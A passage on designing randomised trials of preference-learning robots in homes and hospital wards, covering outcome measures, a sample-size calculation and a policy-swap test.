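2. **Errors:** how often the robot does something that a resident or visitor objects to, recorded separately from dropped plates and other failures of execution. Serious errors need their own count.
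3. **Continued use:** whether the household still uses the robot after the researchers stop visiting and paying, and how often.

Continued use is the hardest outcome to fake, but measuring it requires a large trial. Suppose 60% of homes with the default robot still use it after six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 homes in each of three groups, or 450 in all. Effort and errors vary from week to week, so each home would provide much more data on them, and a smaller trial could measure those first.

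Another test would show whether any benefit comes from learning individual preferences. Halfway through the trial, robots in some of the third group's homes could switch for two weeks to a policy learned in another home. The households would have agreed to this beforehand but wouldn't know when it would happen. If complaints rose, the robot had learned something particular to that household. If nobody noticed, the learning had probably made the robot better in general, and the manufacturer could give everyone the same improved policy.

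Robots that still fail at half their chores would be a poor choice for a trial, because their failures would hide most differences in users' preferences. A hospital delivery robot is a better place to start. Researchers would have to randomise whole wards, since everyone on a ward shares the robot. Most patients leave within days, so the staff would do nearly all the teaching. The trial should therefore record how well patients sleep and how often the robot bothers them. Otherwise, researchers could choose a policy that pleases the nurses but is worse for patients.
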